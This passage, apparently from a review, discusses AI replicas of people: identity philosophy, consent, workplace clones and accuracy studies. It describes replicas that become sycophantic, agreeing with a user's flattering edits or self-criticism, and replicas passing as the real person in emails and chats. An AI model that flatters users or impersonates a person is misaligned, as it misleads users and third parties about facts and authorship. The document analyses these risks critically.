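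*Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* deals more directly with challenge. Shirvani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health professionals and 6 prospective users for about an hour each, using descriptions and scenarios rather than a working clone. Both groups generally favoured a mixture of support and challenge. One counsellor said that many people "really need to be 'disturbed' by counseling", while others doubted that an AI system could tell when someone was ready for it. The interviews provide informed opinions about what could go wrong but don't show how often it would.

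### Why a replica may stop disagreeing

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often rate agreement highly, so models can learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter whoever is talking to them. The risk is greater for a replica, because the person it copies often buys and edits it as well as talking to it. When Maya tells it "I would never say that", she may be correcting a mistake or removing something true that she dislikes. Software that turns every such objection into a new rule will treat both alike. After a year, the replica might agree with her about everything, and she might take that as evidence of its accuracy.

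The self-clone experiments offer some hints that this could happen. Shirvani and colleagues instructed their clones to be supportive, and chose the future-self story partly to explain why the model tended to be more positive than the participant. Some clones also used emoticons and phrases that the participant had never used. Participants often liked these, and the researchers suggest letting future clones learn continuously from conversations. If a clone learned from whatever its user enjoyed, each session could make it more agreeable and less like the person.

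A replica that agrees with a person can also end up agreeing with her self-criticism. One participant wrote that they sometimes felt like "the most useless person in the world", then added that they knew this wasn't true. The clone replied "Ha, exactly!" and called it a shared struggle. It may have been agreeing with the second half of the message, but a good friend would have made that clear. Prospective users in the interview study feared an "echo chamber of negative thoughts", and the professionals worried about excessive praise as well. A system that repeats a person's opinion of herself would produce both problems.

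This evidence is weak because the experiments measured outcomes such as engagement, mood and motivation, and a sycophantic clone might score well on all of them. A direct test would have the original person and a stranger each deny the same documented fact, without offering new evidence or arguments, and count how often the replica backed down for each. If it backed down more often for the original, its deference would be distorting its account of the facts.

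Backing down is not always sycophantic. The replica should concede if Maya produces a later form for £40,000, but keep to the form it has if she only repeats the figure more crossly. A builder could also keep a list of the challenges the replica has withdrawn, with the reason for each, so that Maya could see whether she had answered them or just repeated herself until it gave in.

Leaving traits out of the copy is riskier here than in therapy. Shirvani and colleagues recommend copying selectively, so that a clone doesn't reinforce harmful habits of thought. That makes sense for someone who is anxious and wants support. But if Maya chose what to leave out of her workplace replica, she might start with the four missed Fridays.

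### Criticism in one's own voice

Even when a replica has good reasons to challenge a person, she may believe it because it seems to speak as her. Shirvani and colleagues warn that users may take such a system's output as "privileged self-knowledge" rather than as one interpretation of some data. In their earlier experiment, the clones had only the participant's name and a few minutes of messages to an imaginary friend. Yet one participant said it was "like it understood me", and another felt that it knew what they needed. If encouragement based on so little data can feel like insight, a criticism such as "you avoid conflict" can too.

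Nearly half of the participants found their clone unconvincing, so a familiar manner doesn't persuade everyone. But the people it does persuade are the ones at risk, and better replicas will presumably persuade more people.

As a remedy, Shirvani and colleagues propose that when someone asks a clone about their own deep motives, or for advice on a serious decision, the clone should say that its answer is only one possible perspective. They would let it sound natural for the rest of the conversation, because frequent reminders can spoil the immersion that makes people engage. However, a short disclaimer may not do much to reduce the influence of a voice that someone already trusts, and most useful challenges don't need to be made in that voice. Maya can check a signed form or a count of past launches just as well if the replica presents it as a search result.

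The replica has a better reason to use the person's voice when it is quoting her. When it repeats the worry in her April note about the July renewals, she has some reason to take that worry seriously, because she wrote it. If it composes a new reproach in her style, that reproach is only as credible as the files it is based on, and the replica should show her those files.

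## Whether a replica may say "I" and claim to be the person

The "I" in Maya's April note refers to Maya, even when her replica quotes it. If the replica writes "I'm worried about September", which Maya never wrote, it is less clear whose worry it is. Some philosophers think a good enough replica could be an extension of Maya, so the worry might be partly hers. Others think the replica is only a model of her, and the sentence is a guess about her written in the first person.

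### The replica as an extension of the person

Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, base their case for extension on the philosopher Derek Parfit's work. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a teleporter that scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The copy has the traveller's memories, beliefs, intentions and tastes. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because he denied that a person's existence involves any further fact, such as a soul.

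On his account, what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as Maya remembering a meeting from a year ago or still holding a belief or plan she held then. The more links there are, the stronger it is. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. At forty, Maya may share few memories or beliefs with herself at ten, but she is continuous with that child because in every month between she was strongly connected to herself the month before.

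Parfit also held that any cause of these links will do, so a computer might maintain them. Karpus and Strasser argue that a system whose answers depend on Maya's beliefs and wishes may carry some of her connections. For now it would carry only what they call a "sliver" of her personhood, too little to count as Maya continuing. They leave open whether a psychological connection requires consciousness. If it does, a replica that experiences nothing does not extend Maya at all, though it could still pass her ideas on to other people, as a book does for its author.

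Karpus and Strasser admit that this may sound absurd, and ask whether parts of Jesus and Muhammad would then exist in their followers. One response is to require that a person be able to form beliefs and intentions independently, which would probably exclude replicas and would fit Moran's view that people make up their minds. The other is to accept the result but insist that a sliver of a person is not a person. They also note that a replica differs from a book in a way that matters for the word "I", because an author chooses a book's words and leaves the reader to interpret them, while a replica both chooses words and does some of the interpreting.

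*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (Iglesias, Earp and colleagues, 2024) takes no position on whether a replica literally extends anyone's life. It describes a weaker link, Relation-D, in which the replica reproduces someone's memories, beliefs and personality but has no experiences, and asks whether a person could reasonably care about such a replica for her own sake. Its example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who trains a model on her writing and leaves an outline for the last fifth of her book. After her death, her husband runs the model, and it produces an ending she would have approved. Iglesias and colleagues think it fair to say that she finished the novel through the replica. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the replica is her, since a trusted ghostwriter could have written the same ending from her outline without being her.

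### The replica as a model

The commercial name for these systems, "digital twin", comes from engineering, where it means a computer model that receives a continuous stream of data from a physical object. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, point out that a car's dashboard display meets this definition if it updates from the car's sensors, while a static three-dimensional model does not, however precise. A skill file that isn't continuously updated would not meet it either. They add that people do mistake replicas for the people they model, although no engineer mistakes the model of a turbine for the turbine.

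They then consider when a replica of a person can accurately be called a "twin". On a behaviourist reading, it is enough that people who know the person cannot reliably tell the replica's answers from the person's own. A representational reading also requires the replica to have the information that underlies the person's identity, and to act as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. A model trained only on Parfit's philosophy would fail because it would have no information about his passion for photography. If it guessed this interest from how common it was among men of his background, it would be right for the wrong reason. The most demanding reading, the phenomenal one, requires the replica to experience a conversation much as the person would.

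Annoni and colleagues conclude that current systems fail on all three readings. Their verdict on the behaviourist reading is the least secure, because it relies on an experiment with a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Karpus and Strasser cite to show how hard it was to tell the model from Dennett. Replicas may also get better at imitation, but the point about reasons would still apply. If Maya's replica says "I want September" because most managers in her position would, it has matched her answer without drawing on anything that led her to it.

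*Identity from the Outside* proposes to measure identity purely by whether an observer can tell two things apart. It defines indiscernibility as one minus the observer's advantage in distinguishing them under a stated procedure. A common measure of advantage is twice the success rate minus one. In Wellyanto and colleagues' short guessing game, friends were right 65% of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.3 and an indiscernibility of 0.7. Even if the score had been 1, the replica and the real author would still have been separate. The score measures how easily friends confuse the two under the rules of that game, and different rules would give a different score.

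Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, or exact likeness, from numerical identity, or being one and the same thing. Annoni and colleagues borrow Parfit's example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike but are still two balls. The word "twin" already implies two individuals, so even a perfect digital twin would have no claim to be Maya. Annoni and colleagues suggest role-play as a more promising description, though they say it needs further work. An actor playing Hamlet can say "I" without claiming to be Hamlet.

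### Two continuations of one past

The extension view is hardest to defend when the person is still alive, because the person and the replica then both continue from the same past. Parfit considered a case of this kind, in which a surgeon transplants each half of A's brain into a new body, and two people, B and C, wake up with A's memories and character. B and C have equally good claims to be A, so choosing one of them would be arbitrary. They can't both be A, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are clearly two people who could live in different cities. Yet if only B had woken up, most people who accept the psychological view would say that A had survived.

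Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival. B and C each have what matters, even if neither is A. He also thought some questions about identity are "empty", meaning that someone who knew all the facts could answer them only by deciding how to use the words.

A dead man's family can say that he lives on in his replica. Maya is alive, so anyone who says that her replica is Maya must also explain who the living woman is. In April, Maya favoured a June launch, as her planning note records. She has since changed her mind but the note is unchanged, so on this point the replica is more like the Maya of April than she is. If likeness to her past self gave something the right to speak as Maya, the replica would have the better claim here, and she would be wrong to correct it.

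Karpus and Strasser could fairly reply that connectedness has to be counted as a whole, and that Maya has far more of it than any chatbot. They also say that something can extend a person without being identical to her. But on that view a replica is at most a small part of Maya, so it has no basis for announcing in the channel that it is Maya.

Parfit also imagined a scanner that leaves the traveller unharmed, so he can talk to his copy on Mars over an intercom. The traveller then learns that the scan has damaged his heart and he will die within days. Parfit thought the traveller should regard dying while his copy lives on as about as good as surviving. Many people find that hard to accept, and two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, which Iglesias and colleagues discuss, suggest why. In the first, a soldier can go on a fatal mission himself or send a perfect biological copy. McMahan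 thinks most people would send the copy. In the second, a Pentagon employee has a minute before a nuclear strike to transmit a blueprint that a machine in Alaska will use to build a copy of the employee. Most people, he thinks, would prefer that to leaving no copy.

People seem to value a copy when it is all that will remain of them, but to treat it as someone else while they are still alive. McMahan explains this by the physical continuity of the brain, which the copy lacks. *Reasons and Persons* has other opponents too. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the psychological view as one of the leading theories but notes that Bernard Williams and Eric Olson defend physical criteria, under which Maya's replica could not be Maya. McMahan did not survey anyone, and in his cases he reports only what he expects people to say. Still, his copies are flesh and blood and can suffer, so if people are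 reluctant to identify with them, they have less reason to identify with a chatbot.

More than one replica may also claim to be the same person. In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski expect people to have several replicas at once, such as one for the family, one for the public and one to carry on a project, and they ask which of these fragments would be "(most) us". They are writing about replicas that outlive the person, but a living manager could easily have one replica for her staff and another for customers. If Maya's two replicas both said "I" and gave different launch dates, Daniel would have two conflicting answers in her name before she had typed anything.

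The branching problem does not arise for those who regard the replica as a model, because on their view there is one Maya and some programs that imitate her with varying success. Karpus and Strasser reason differently but reach much the same practical advice. They recommend always telling people that a replica is only a partial extension of someone and will sometimes say things very different from what the person would have said.

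The two views differ more over responsibility. If the replica is partly Maya, she has some claim to own what it produces, and Karpus and Strasser accept that she would then share responsibility for the effects. They think people should share this responsibility at least when they consented to their replicas, and find it rather repugnant to hold people responsible when they did not consent, particularly while those people are alive. Someone who believes her replica is part of her therefore has more reason to control when it says "I", since she may have to answer for what it says.

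### Three ways to answer the same question

Suppose Daniel asks in the team's channel whether to hire contractors to finish the testing. Maya is there, reading, and the replica answers first.

The replica could write, "I think we should hire them." Taken literally, this means the speaker now holds that view. If "I" means Maya, the sentence may well be false, because she might not have thought about contractors until Daniel asked. Daniel knows that the account belongs to the replica, but he may still take Maya's silence as agreement. A finance officer who receives the sentence in a forwarded screenshot, under Maya's name and photograph, cannot tell that she did not write it.

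"She would probably say yes" is a prediction, so it leaves Maya free to disagree, and she can say at once whether it was right. It is most likely to mislead someone who reads "probably" as a measured probability when the model has only produced a common phrase. When Maya is in the channel, it also leaves her checking a forecast about herself, the drawback already described.

The replica could also write, "She wrote in 2024 that contractors cost more than they save." This is a claim about a document, so it stays true even if Maya has changed her mind. It can still mislead Daniel if he assumes that she holds the same view now, or if her note was about designers rather than testers. Language models sometimes invent quotations, so the replica should link to the document. Of the three answers, only this one gives Maya something she may not already have, and she can respond to it without first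 disowning it.

Some builders have limited a replica to the person's own words. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes Fredbot, a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made of his dead father. It answers only in exact quotations from what his father left behind, so it can't say anything about events after his death, but it also can't attribute a new opinion to him. Morris and Brubaker call a system that speaks as the dead person a "reincarnation", and one that speaks about them a "representation".

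In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), sixteen bereaved people each chatted for about 20 minutes with a first-person version of someone they had lost, and for about 20 minutes with a third-person version that introduced itself as a kind of family archivist. GPT-4 wrote the replies from the participant's description of the person, and a researcher checked them before sending. Participants preferred the first-person version for its immediacy, but feared coming to rely on it too much. Some found the third-person version steadying because it was more distant, while others found it detached. Many talked to the archivist as though it were the dead person.

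So speaking in the third person doesn't reliably stop people from treating a replica as the person, at least when they badly want to talk to her. The study was small, and its participants all knew the real person was dead, so none of them could have been mistaken about who was typing. People in Maya's channel could be, so the third person may do more to prevent confusion there than it did for the bereaved.

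Manning and colleagues give "Jenny wants you to know that she misses you" as an example of the third-person style. If Jenny were alive, that sentence would be no more honest than "I miss you", since both report a feeling that she may not have. Replacing "I" with "she" helps only if the rest of the sentence also changes to something the replica has grounds for saying.

In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine a close friend, Eve, talking to someone's replica. They conclude that she "isn't actually chatting with me", because the person is not there to share the experience and may not even know that the conversation happened. They allow that a replica could still be of some use, for instance by keeping a lonely grandparent company between video calls.

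"I" can also refer to the software. When a replica writes "I searched the minutes", the sentence is true of the program but not of Maya. If the message ends "and I want September", "I" now means Maya, and nothing marks the change. When Maya is present, the simplest rule is for the replica to use "I" for the software and "she" for Maya, or "you" when addressing her.

### Counterfeit people

In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett argued that artificial people who pass for real ones endanger democracy, not just the individuals who misunderstand what they are dealing with. He reasoned that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that these fakes will let the powerful distract, confuse and frighten citizens into giving up control. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".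 He wanted the law to ban making them and passing them on, much as it does with counterfeit money.

His argument is about all artificial people, and a workplace replica that colleagues know to be software differs from what he feared. But the comparison with money explains a harm to the original person that the other arguments leave out. Forged banknotes make shopkeepers suspicious of real ones. If Maya's replica regularly writes "I approve" in her style, her colleagues may start to doubt the message when she writes it herself, and she will have to prove that she wrote it.

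Morris and Brubaker describe a use close to what Dennett criticizes. A busy professional has a replica answer her less important emails so well that her correspondents think she wrote the replies. Her correspondents have not agreed to this, though she may have. Kirkpatrick's argument about forged cheques implies that her consent removes the wrong done to her, but it does not address any wrong done to her correspondents.

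Karpus and Strasser report that Dennett explicitly consented to the model of him, on the condition that no third party got access to it and that it did not outlive him. The researchers deleted it after his death.

### Staying in character

A replica can say "I" without deceiving anyone if everybody present knows it is a simulation. Hoffman's viewers could see him sitting opposite Reid AI, and the interview would have been strange if the replica had called him "he" throughout. A replica can also stay in character while refusing to act for the person. Sadki's replica turned down the false email to the board while still speaking as Watkins.

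A performance can still harm someone who knows it is one. Karpus and Strasser recount a project by Laokoon, a Berlin artists' collective, which reconstructed a stranger's life from five years of her anonymised Google searches and had an actress perform it on film. The group then found the woman and introduced her to the actress. She said that much of the portrayal was strikingly accurate, down to how she had felt at the time. She eventually insisted on stopping, because her own memories had begun to mix with the performance and she could no longer tell which parts were true. This is one person's experience, and the performer was human, but the performance confused her about her own past even though she knew what it was. An original talking to her replica should be able to end the performance at any point without giving a reason.

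The shared understanding can also lapse when someone joins the channel late or copies one line into an email. A replica can stay in character for a rehearsal among people who have agreed to it, but it should drop the character when a newcomer arrives or when somebody is about to act on what it says. If someone asks "Do you approve this?", the replica should treat it as a question about authority, even if nobody has asked whether it is Maya.

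When someone sincerely asks "Is that really you, Maya?", the replica should say no and say where she is, for example, "No, this is software that uses Maya's messages up to 1 November. She's in this channel and can answer you." Sincere questions can be hard to tell from playful ones. Unless everyone has agreed to a guessing game, the replica should assume the question is sincere, since answering a joke honestly does little harm and a false answer would deceive anyone who really wanted to know.

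The people most completely fooled by a replica have no reason to ask whether it is one, so an honest answer on request is not enough. The professional's correspondents, for example, would never think to check. This is a reason for the replica to identify itself at the start, as Sadki's does, whatever the law on labelling requires. Karpus and Strasser would also have it disclose how strongly it is connected to the person, though they concede that this would be difficult to determine. A list of its sources and their dates would be easier to produce and more useful to Daniel than a percentage.

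Maya might ask the replica whether it is her. If Parfit is right, part of the answer may be only a choice of words, and a confident "yes" would be as unfounded as a claim about souls. The replica can tell her what it was built from and which of her recent decisions it has no record of.

Maya might also instruct the replica to say that it is her, perhaps to get a supplier off the phone. She can authorise it to approve the supplier's invoice, but her instruction doesn't make the claim true, and the supplier hasn't agreed to the pretence. The replica could instead say "Maya has authorised me to approve this", which would get the invoice paid just as well.

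## Replicas made without permission

Maya chose to have a replica, but Martin Seligman, an American psychologist known for positive psychology, learned about his from an email. A former graduate student, Yukun Zhao, wrote that his team had spent two months building a "virtual Seligman". According to *A New Kind of AI Copy Can Fully Replicate Famous People*, by the Politico reporter Mohar Chatterjee, the team, based in Beijing and Wuhan, had trained it on 15 of Seligman's books without asking him. The entrepreneur Alex Furmansky similarly made a chatbot of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts and used it to counsel himself through a break-up. He wrote a blog post about it, which a friend forwarded to Perel.

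The first question about a replica made without permission is whether anyone should have built it, and only then whether it should defer to the person it copies or argue with her.

### Whether builders have to ask

On the strictest view, nobody may build a replica of a living person unless that person has agreed to that particular replica and can later withdraw that agreement. The legal scholar Tim Wu told Chatterjee that unsanctioned copying is "something close to body snatching".

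*“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) gives the most developed argument for requiring consent, using episodes of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. An engineer, Geordi La Forge, asks the ship's computer to build an interactive version of another engineer, Leah Brahms, from her technical records so that it can help him with a problem. He becomes attached to it. When the real Brahms comes aboard, she doesn't behave as he expects, and she is angry when she finds the program. La Forge was entitled to read her records, but Young argues that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate". Surveillance lets people observe someone and profiling lets them draw conclusions about her, but a replica also gives them something to talk to in her place, on terms she has no say in.

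Young tests this with a replica that somebody builds in private, talks to once and deletes, so the original never learns of it. He thinks this may still infringe her authority over the use of her identity, though only weakly. The obvious objection is that people often imagine conversations with others and need no permission. Young replies that a replica exists outside the user's head and answers back. That difference is real but seems small when nobody else ever meets the replica. If a man writes out both sides of an argument with his boss, the imagined conversation also exists outside his head, but few people would say he had wronged her.

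Young calls the right he defends presumptive, meaning that the builder has to justify the replica but sometimes can. His view is therefore not the strictest one.

At the other extreme, people may argue that anyone should be free to build replicas from published work for research, criticism, parody and teaching. Authors publish so that others will learn from them, and they can't choose who argues with them. A lecturer can already play Seligman in front of a class. If replicas always needed consent, a politician could forbid satirical ones and a scholar could license only those that flatter. Young accepts that biographical films, satire and parody can be made without consent, and that replicas may share some of that freedom.

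This argument does not cover private messages, which nobody published. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people write in a private channel under that channel's norms, and that sending a message there is not consent to its reuse elsewhere. The argument also fits parody better than it fits Perel's chatbot. A satirist uses a replica to comment on the original, whereas Furmansky used his to get something like the counselling that Perel provides. He and Zhao both told Chatterjee that they wanted to make the knowledge of a few brilliant people more widely available. Zhao hoped to help people in China who struggle to find confidential therapy. But he also said that "Marty has a big brand name", and a brand is separate from the knowledge in a book.

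Between these extremes, one can weigh each replica's likely harm against its purpose. Two recent frameworks, both co-written by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, do this in part.

### Five conditions for a permissible replica

In 2024 Nyholm and John Danaher proposed a "minimally viable permissibility principle", named after the "minimally viable products" of software companies. They wanted a rule that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. Under this principle, creating and using a replica is permissible if five conditions are met.

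The first is informed consent. The original must know that someone is copying her, who is doing it and why. She should be able to try the replica before anyone else does and to veto its release. She can withdraw at any time, and any change in the replica's form or use requires fresh consent. Danaher and Nyholm consider a man who throws darts at a picture of his boss in his bedroom and asks why he may not build a private replica of her for the same purpose. They answer that a replica is hard to keep private and that building one means gathering much more of her personal data than a picture requires.

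The replica must also do some good, though very little is enough. Talking to a copy of yourself because it amuses you would qualify. The good has to be one that other people could recognise, which rules out a fraudster's profit.

Transparency requires that people know they are dealing with a replica. Danaher and Nyholm extend this requirement to the person being replicated. Someone with dementia might not understand that the voice talking like her is a program, and Danaher and Nyholm would not let her use the replica if she didn't.

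Builders must take suitable steps against harm, which Danaher and Nyholm expect to be the hardest condition to meet. A digital replica is harder to contain than a biological clone, which could be locked in a room, because it is as easy to copy as a music file. By default, they make whoever has the most control over the replica's effects responsible for limiting the harm.

Finally, the situation must not call for the real person. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a man who is too busy to talk to his spouse in the evenings and sends his replica instead. The spouse wants him to listen, and no replica can do that for him. Danaher and Nyholm accept that people will disagree about when the real person is needed. For example, a student may want to see her teacher, while the teacher thinks a replica will do.

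Seligman's chatbot plainly failed the first condition when Zhao's team built it, but that doesn't prove that building it was wrong. Danaher and Nyholm say only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a replica permissible, and they allow that other combinations might be enough too. They also say that a replica becomes less permissible the further it falls short. The principle is therefore most useful to someone planning a replica with the original's help. It gives a person who discovers an unauthorised replica of themselves a reason to complain, but it doesn't settle whether making the replica was wrong.

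Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* finds a different gap, arguing that the principle needs enforceable legal rights behind it.

### Weighing harm by context

The newer framework, which Hurshman and colleagues published in July 2026, centres on harm and proportionality. Four values support them: permission to use information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The importance of each value can vary between medicine, education, memorials and entertainment. *Beyond Deepfakes* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, explains that the framework came out of an experts' meeting in Singapore in September 2025. It treats replicas as tools for particular contexts, so approval for one use would not carry over to another.

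The two frameworks would probably lead to different conclusions in the following case. A philosophy lecturer builds a replica of a living philosopher from her published books. He labels it clearly, lets 20 students argue with it for one term, and plans to delete it afterwards. The philosopher hears about it and objects. The replica does not satisfy Danaher and Nyholm's principle, because she never consented and has now refused. Hurshman and colleagues' framework could allow it, since the harm is slight, few people have access, and the information was already public.

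Frameworks for consent might also differ over a salesman who agrees to a replica built from ten years of email with his clients. Danaher and Nyholm ask for the consent of the person copied, which he has given. But the clients wrote half of the emails, and a framework that considers permission for the information itself gives a more direct reason to ask whether they agreed. Wellyanto and colleagues removed other people's names from their replica's material and found that this can also remove useful information.

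Weighing gives the more sensible answer about the seminar, but unlike a consent rule, it usually leaves the judgment to the builder, who wants the replica to exist. Zhao had a good purpose, yet Chatterjee notes that Chinese users who confide in the chatbot may be sharing their thoughts with the authorities. An enthusiastic builder could easily give that risk too little weight.

Young's presumption helps here because the builder would have to give reasons if the original objected. The lecturer would have to explain why his students need a replica that speaks as the philosopher. If they would learn as much from a program that explained her arguments in the third person, he should switch to that.

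### Approval after the fact

Seligman was impressed by his replica and sent it to friends and family to see whether its advice was as good as his. He said his wife was "blown away". At 81, he had been thinking about his legacy, and he called the prospect of his work outliving him "as close to immortality as a scientist can come". When other AI companies asked to license his writings, he refused because he didn't know or trust them. He had reason to be careful, since the CIA had drawn on his research into learned helplessness without his knowledge when it developed its interrogation methods after the September 11 attacks.

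At the SXSW conference in 2023, Perel seemed more astonished than angry and called her chatbot "artificial intimacy". Chatterjee reports that Perel decided to accept it. Perel's representative was more guarded, saying that Perel had not endorsed or encouraged Furmansky and had not waived her right to take legal action.

Seligman approved of his replica, while Perel seems only to have tolerated hers. Seligman's approval gave Zhao permission to carry on, but Zhao still hadn't asked beforehand. In Kirkpatrick's example of the forged cheque, A might hear what B has done and tell him to keep the £50. A has then given up his complaint, but B still forged the signature. If later approval erased the earlier wrong, builders would do best to build first and ask once the replica was impressive.

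People who discover a finished replica of themselves are also under some pressure to accept it, because it may already have users and its builder may be a friend. Chatterjee doubts that Seligman or Perel could have shut theirs down, and people often accept what they can't prevent. Seligman's approval is still fairly strong evidence of consent, because he had tried the chatbot many times, knew its builder and had shown that he could say no to others. Perel's tolerance is much weaker evidence, and a builder in Furmansky's position should not treat it as permission. At the least, his chatbot should tell users that she has not endorsed it.

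Two cases can't show how most people would react. Both people were public figures who had published a lot, and each replica passed on ideas that the person had spent a career trying to spread.

### Whether an employee can say no

Seligman could turn companies away because none of them employed him. On 30 March 2026 Tianyi Zhou, a researcher in Shanghai, released colleague.skill, the software that turns a co-worker's messages and documents into files for an AI agent. According to Hou, he wrote it in four hours. Parts of it read like a parody of office life. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) reports that it offered ready-made personalities such as "Alibaba flavor" and promised to copy a colleague's techniques for avoiding blame. Within five days it had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Starring a project is more like bookmarking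 it than using it, so the count is a poor measure of how many people made a replica.

Other developers soon adapted the idea to bosses, academic supervisors and former partners. One person wrote, perhaps as a joke, that he had fed in 20 gigabytes of screenshots and spent 300 dollars, and that the replica "told me she never loved me". Nothing suggests that he had asked her permission to make it.

The gaming company in Shandong did ask its departing employee, an HR specialist, for permission. The employee, whom City News Service describes as a woman and Hou as a man, agreed to the replica and apparently found it "kind of fun". A colleague called it "a bit dumb". This is the most positive case in the Chinese coverage, but the reports leave out most of the details needed to judge whether the consent was informed, such as how long the replica may run and whether the company may give it new tasks.

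Staff who are not leaving have more to lose by refusing. Hou reports that some companies now require employees to "submit skills". Deng Xiaoxian, a product manager with a law degree, responded with an "anti-distillation" tool, which rewrites these submissions so that they still look professional but contain nothing useful. Hou's newspaper, China Daily, tried it on advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific, active scene. The tool returned advice that openings "can take different forms". Caixin Global reports that the tool has drawn more than 4 million views.

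Many of those viewers were probably just amused. Still, an employee who could safely refuse would not need to hand over a hollow document. Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become ‘skills’* that workers often cannot refuse such systems or share in the earnings, and have little power to correct what the systems say. A former employee who came across her replica giving bad advice under her name might be unable to correct it.

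Zhou and colleagues write that responsible use requires "explicit participation" and must not be mandatory. However, they leave consent to a separate review, and the managers who want the replica are best placed to arrange that review.

An employee can still consent to a replica, and her consent is credible when she loses nothing by refusing. An employer could make credible consent more likely by asking only after settling her pay and reference, accepting an ordinary handover note instead of a replica, and naming an end date for the replica.

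The employer also needs consent more for some parts of a replica than for others. Colleague.skill stores how an employee works and how she comes across in separate files, and the first can run without the second. A checklist that puts login security ahead of minor issues is much like the handover notes employees have always written. A program that greets her old team as her "digital avatar" also takes her name and manner, which are not part of any ordinary job. Much of what makes someone good at a job is unwritten know-how that falls between the two. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University told reporters that such know-how should in principle belong to the individual, but that the boundaries need clearer rules.

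### When the original says stop

Suppose Daniel builds a replica from Maya's messages while she is on leave. She returns to find it answering questions in the team's channel as "Maya" and tells it to stop.

The replica should stop speaking as her immediately. It doesn't need to establish who she is first, because a pause does little harm and Daniel can reverse it if someone else typed the instruction.

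She should then be able to find out who built the replica, what it was built from, who consulted it and what it told them in her name. If Daniel had asked her properly, she would have known the first two before it ran. She has to get this information before the replica is deleted, because deletion could destroy the evidence. An original should not see everything, though. Seligman has a fair claim to know what sort of advice his chatbot gives, but not to read what anxious strangers have told it.

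After that, Maya can reasonably insist on deletion. Her request should also cover any archived versions, which may survive when Daniel deletes the current file. Caixin Global describes a case in which only the replica's output was removed. Li Yao, a video editor, found after resigning that her former company was using an AI clone of her voice in advertisements without her consent. She spends her evenings finding and reporting the videos, but new ones quickly replace those that are taken down, so she needs the company to delete the cloned voice itself.

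Daniel can destroy whatever generates the replica's answers but keep its past answers, marked as never having come from Maya, because colleagues such as Priya may have relied on them.

If the original agreed to a replica and then changes her mind, her former employer did nothing wrong by using it until then, and may have planned around it. The employer should still stop using her name and manner at once, but could keep the checklist. *Non-death loss and GenAI*, which concerns replicas of living people whom illness has changed, proposes checking periodically that consent still holds. In a workplace, these checks would spare former employees from having to discover a new use and object to it.

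Parody is an exception because it doesn't need consent. If a minister tells a satirical replica of himself to shut down, it can carry on, as long as nobody could mistake it for him.

Deletion also cannot rule out a new imitation, whatever the builder does. Daniel could erase every file and then tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as Maya. Young counts even this as a simulation if the result is specific enough to the person, though he thinks a weaker claim may apply when nothing persists. The chatbot would imitate Maya poorly, but it could imitate Seligman much better if the model had learned from his books in training, and Seligman would have no file to ask anyone to delete. Only the model's developer could prevent this, by making the model decline to play Seligman, but that would also stop the lecturer's students from arguing with a simulated Seligman.

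## How well replicas know the people they copy

Seligman judged his replica by asking whether its advice was as good as his own. A chatbot can pass that test with advice he would endorse but would not have given. Researchers use a stricter test, in which the person and the replica answer the same questions separately and the score is how often their answers match. A replica that is nearly always right about Maya has better grounds for contradicting her than one that is often wrong, so the results bear on how a replica should behave in front of the person it copies.

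### A thousand people, asked twice

The best-known test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, covering people's life stories, families, work, health, money and politics, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. To make each replica, the researchers gave the person's whole transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to answer as that person would.

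The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test, played five games for real money and took part in social science experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The repeat was necessary because people do not always agree with themselves. On the survey, participants gave the same answer both times for 81.25% of the questions, a rate known as their self-consistency. The replicas matched participants' first answers 68.85% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the second figure by the first to get what they call normalised accuracy:

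0.6885 / 0.8125 = 0.85

The average replica got about 55 of the 177 answers wrong, while the average participant changed about 33 of their own answers when asked again. The widely repeated claim that the replicas were 85% accurate compares their accuracy with the participants' own consistency, but many people will take it to mean that the replicas got 85% of the answers right.

### What changed in the 2026 version

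Park and colleagues have since revised the paper heavily and changed its title twice. An intermediate version was called *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), that version gave normalised scores of 0.83 for replicas built from interviews and 0.86 for those that also had the person's survey answers. The latest version, from November 2026, is called *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. It replaces GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and drops 27 survey questions that were too close to the interviewer's questions. The table gives its results for the remaining 150.

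| What the model had about the person | Answers matching the person's first answers | Mismatches in 150 questions | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, party and ideology | 60.4% | 59 | 0.77 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 60 | 0.76 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 46 | 0.88 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 46 | 0.88 |
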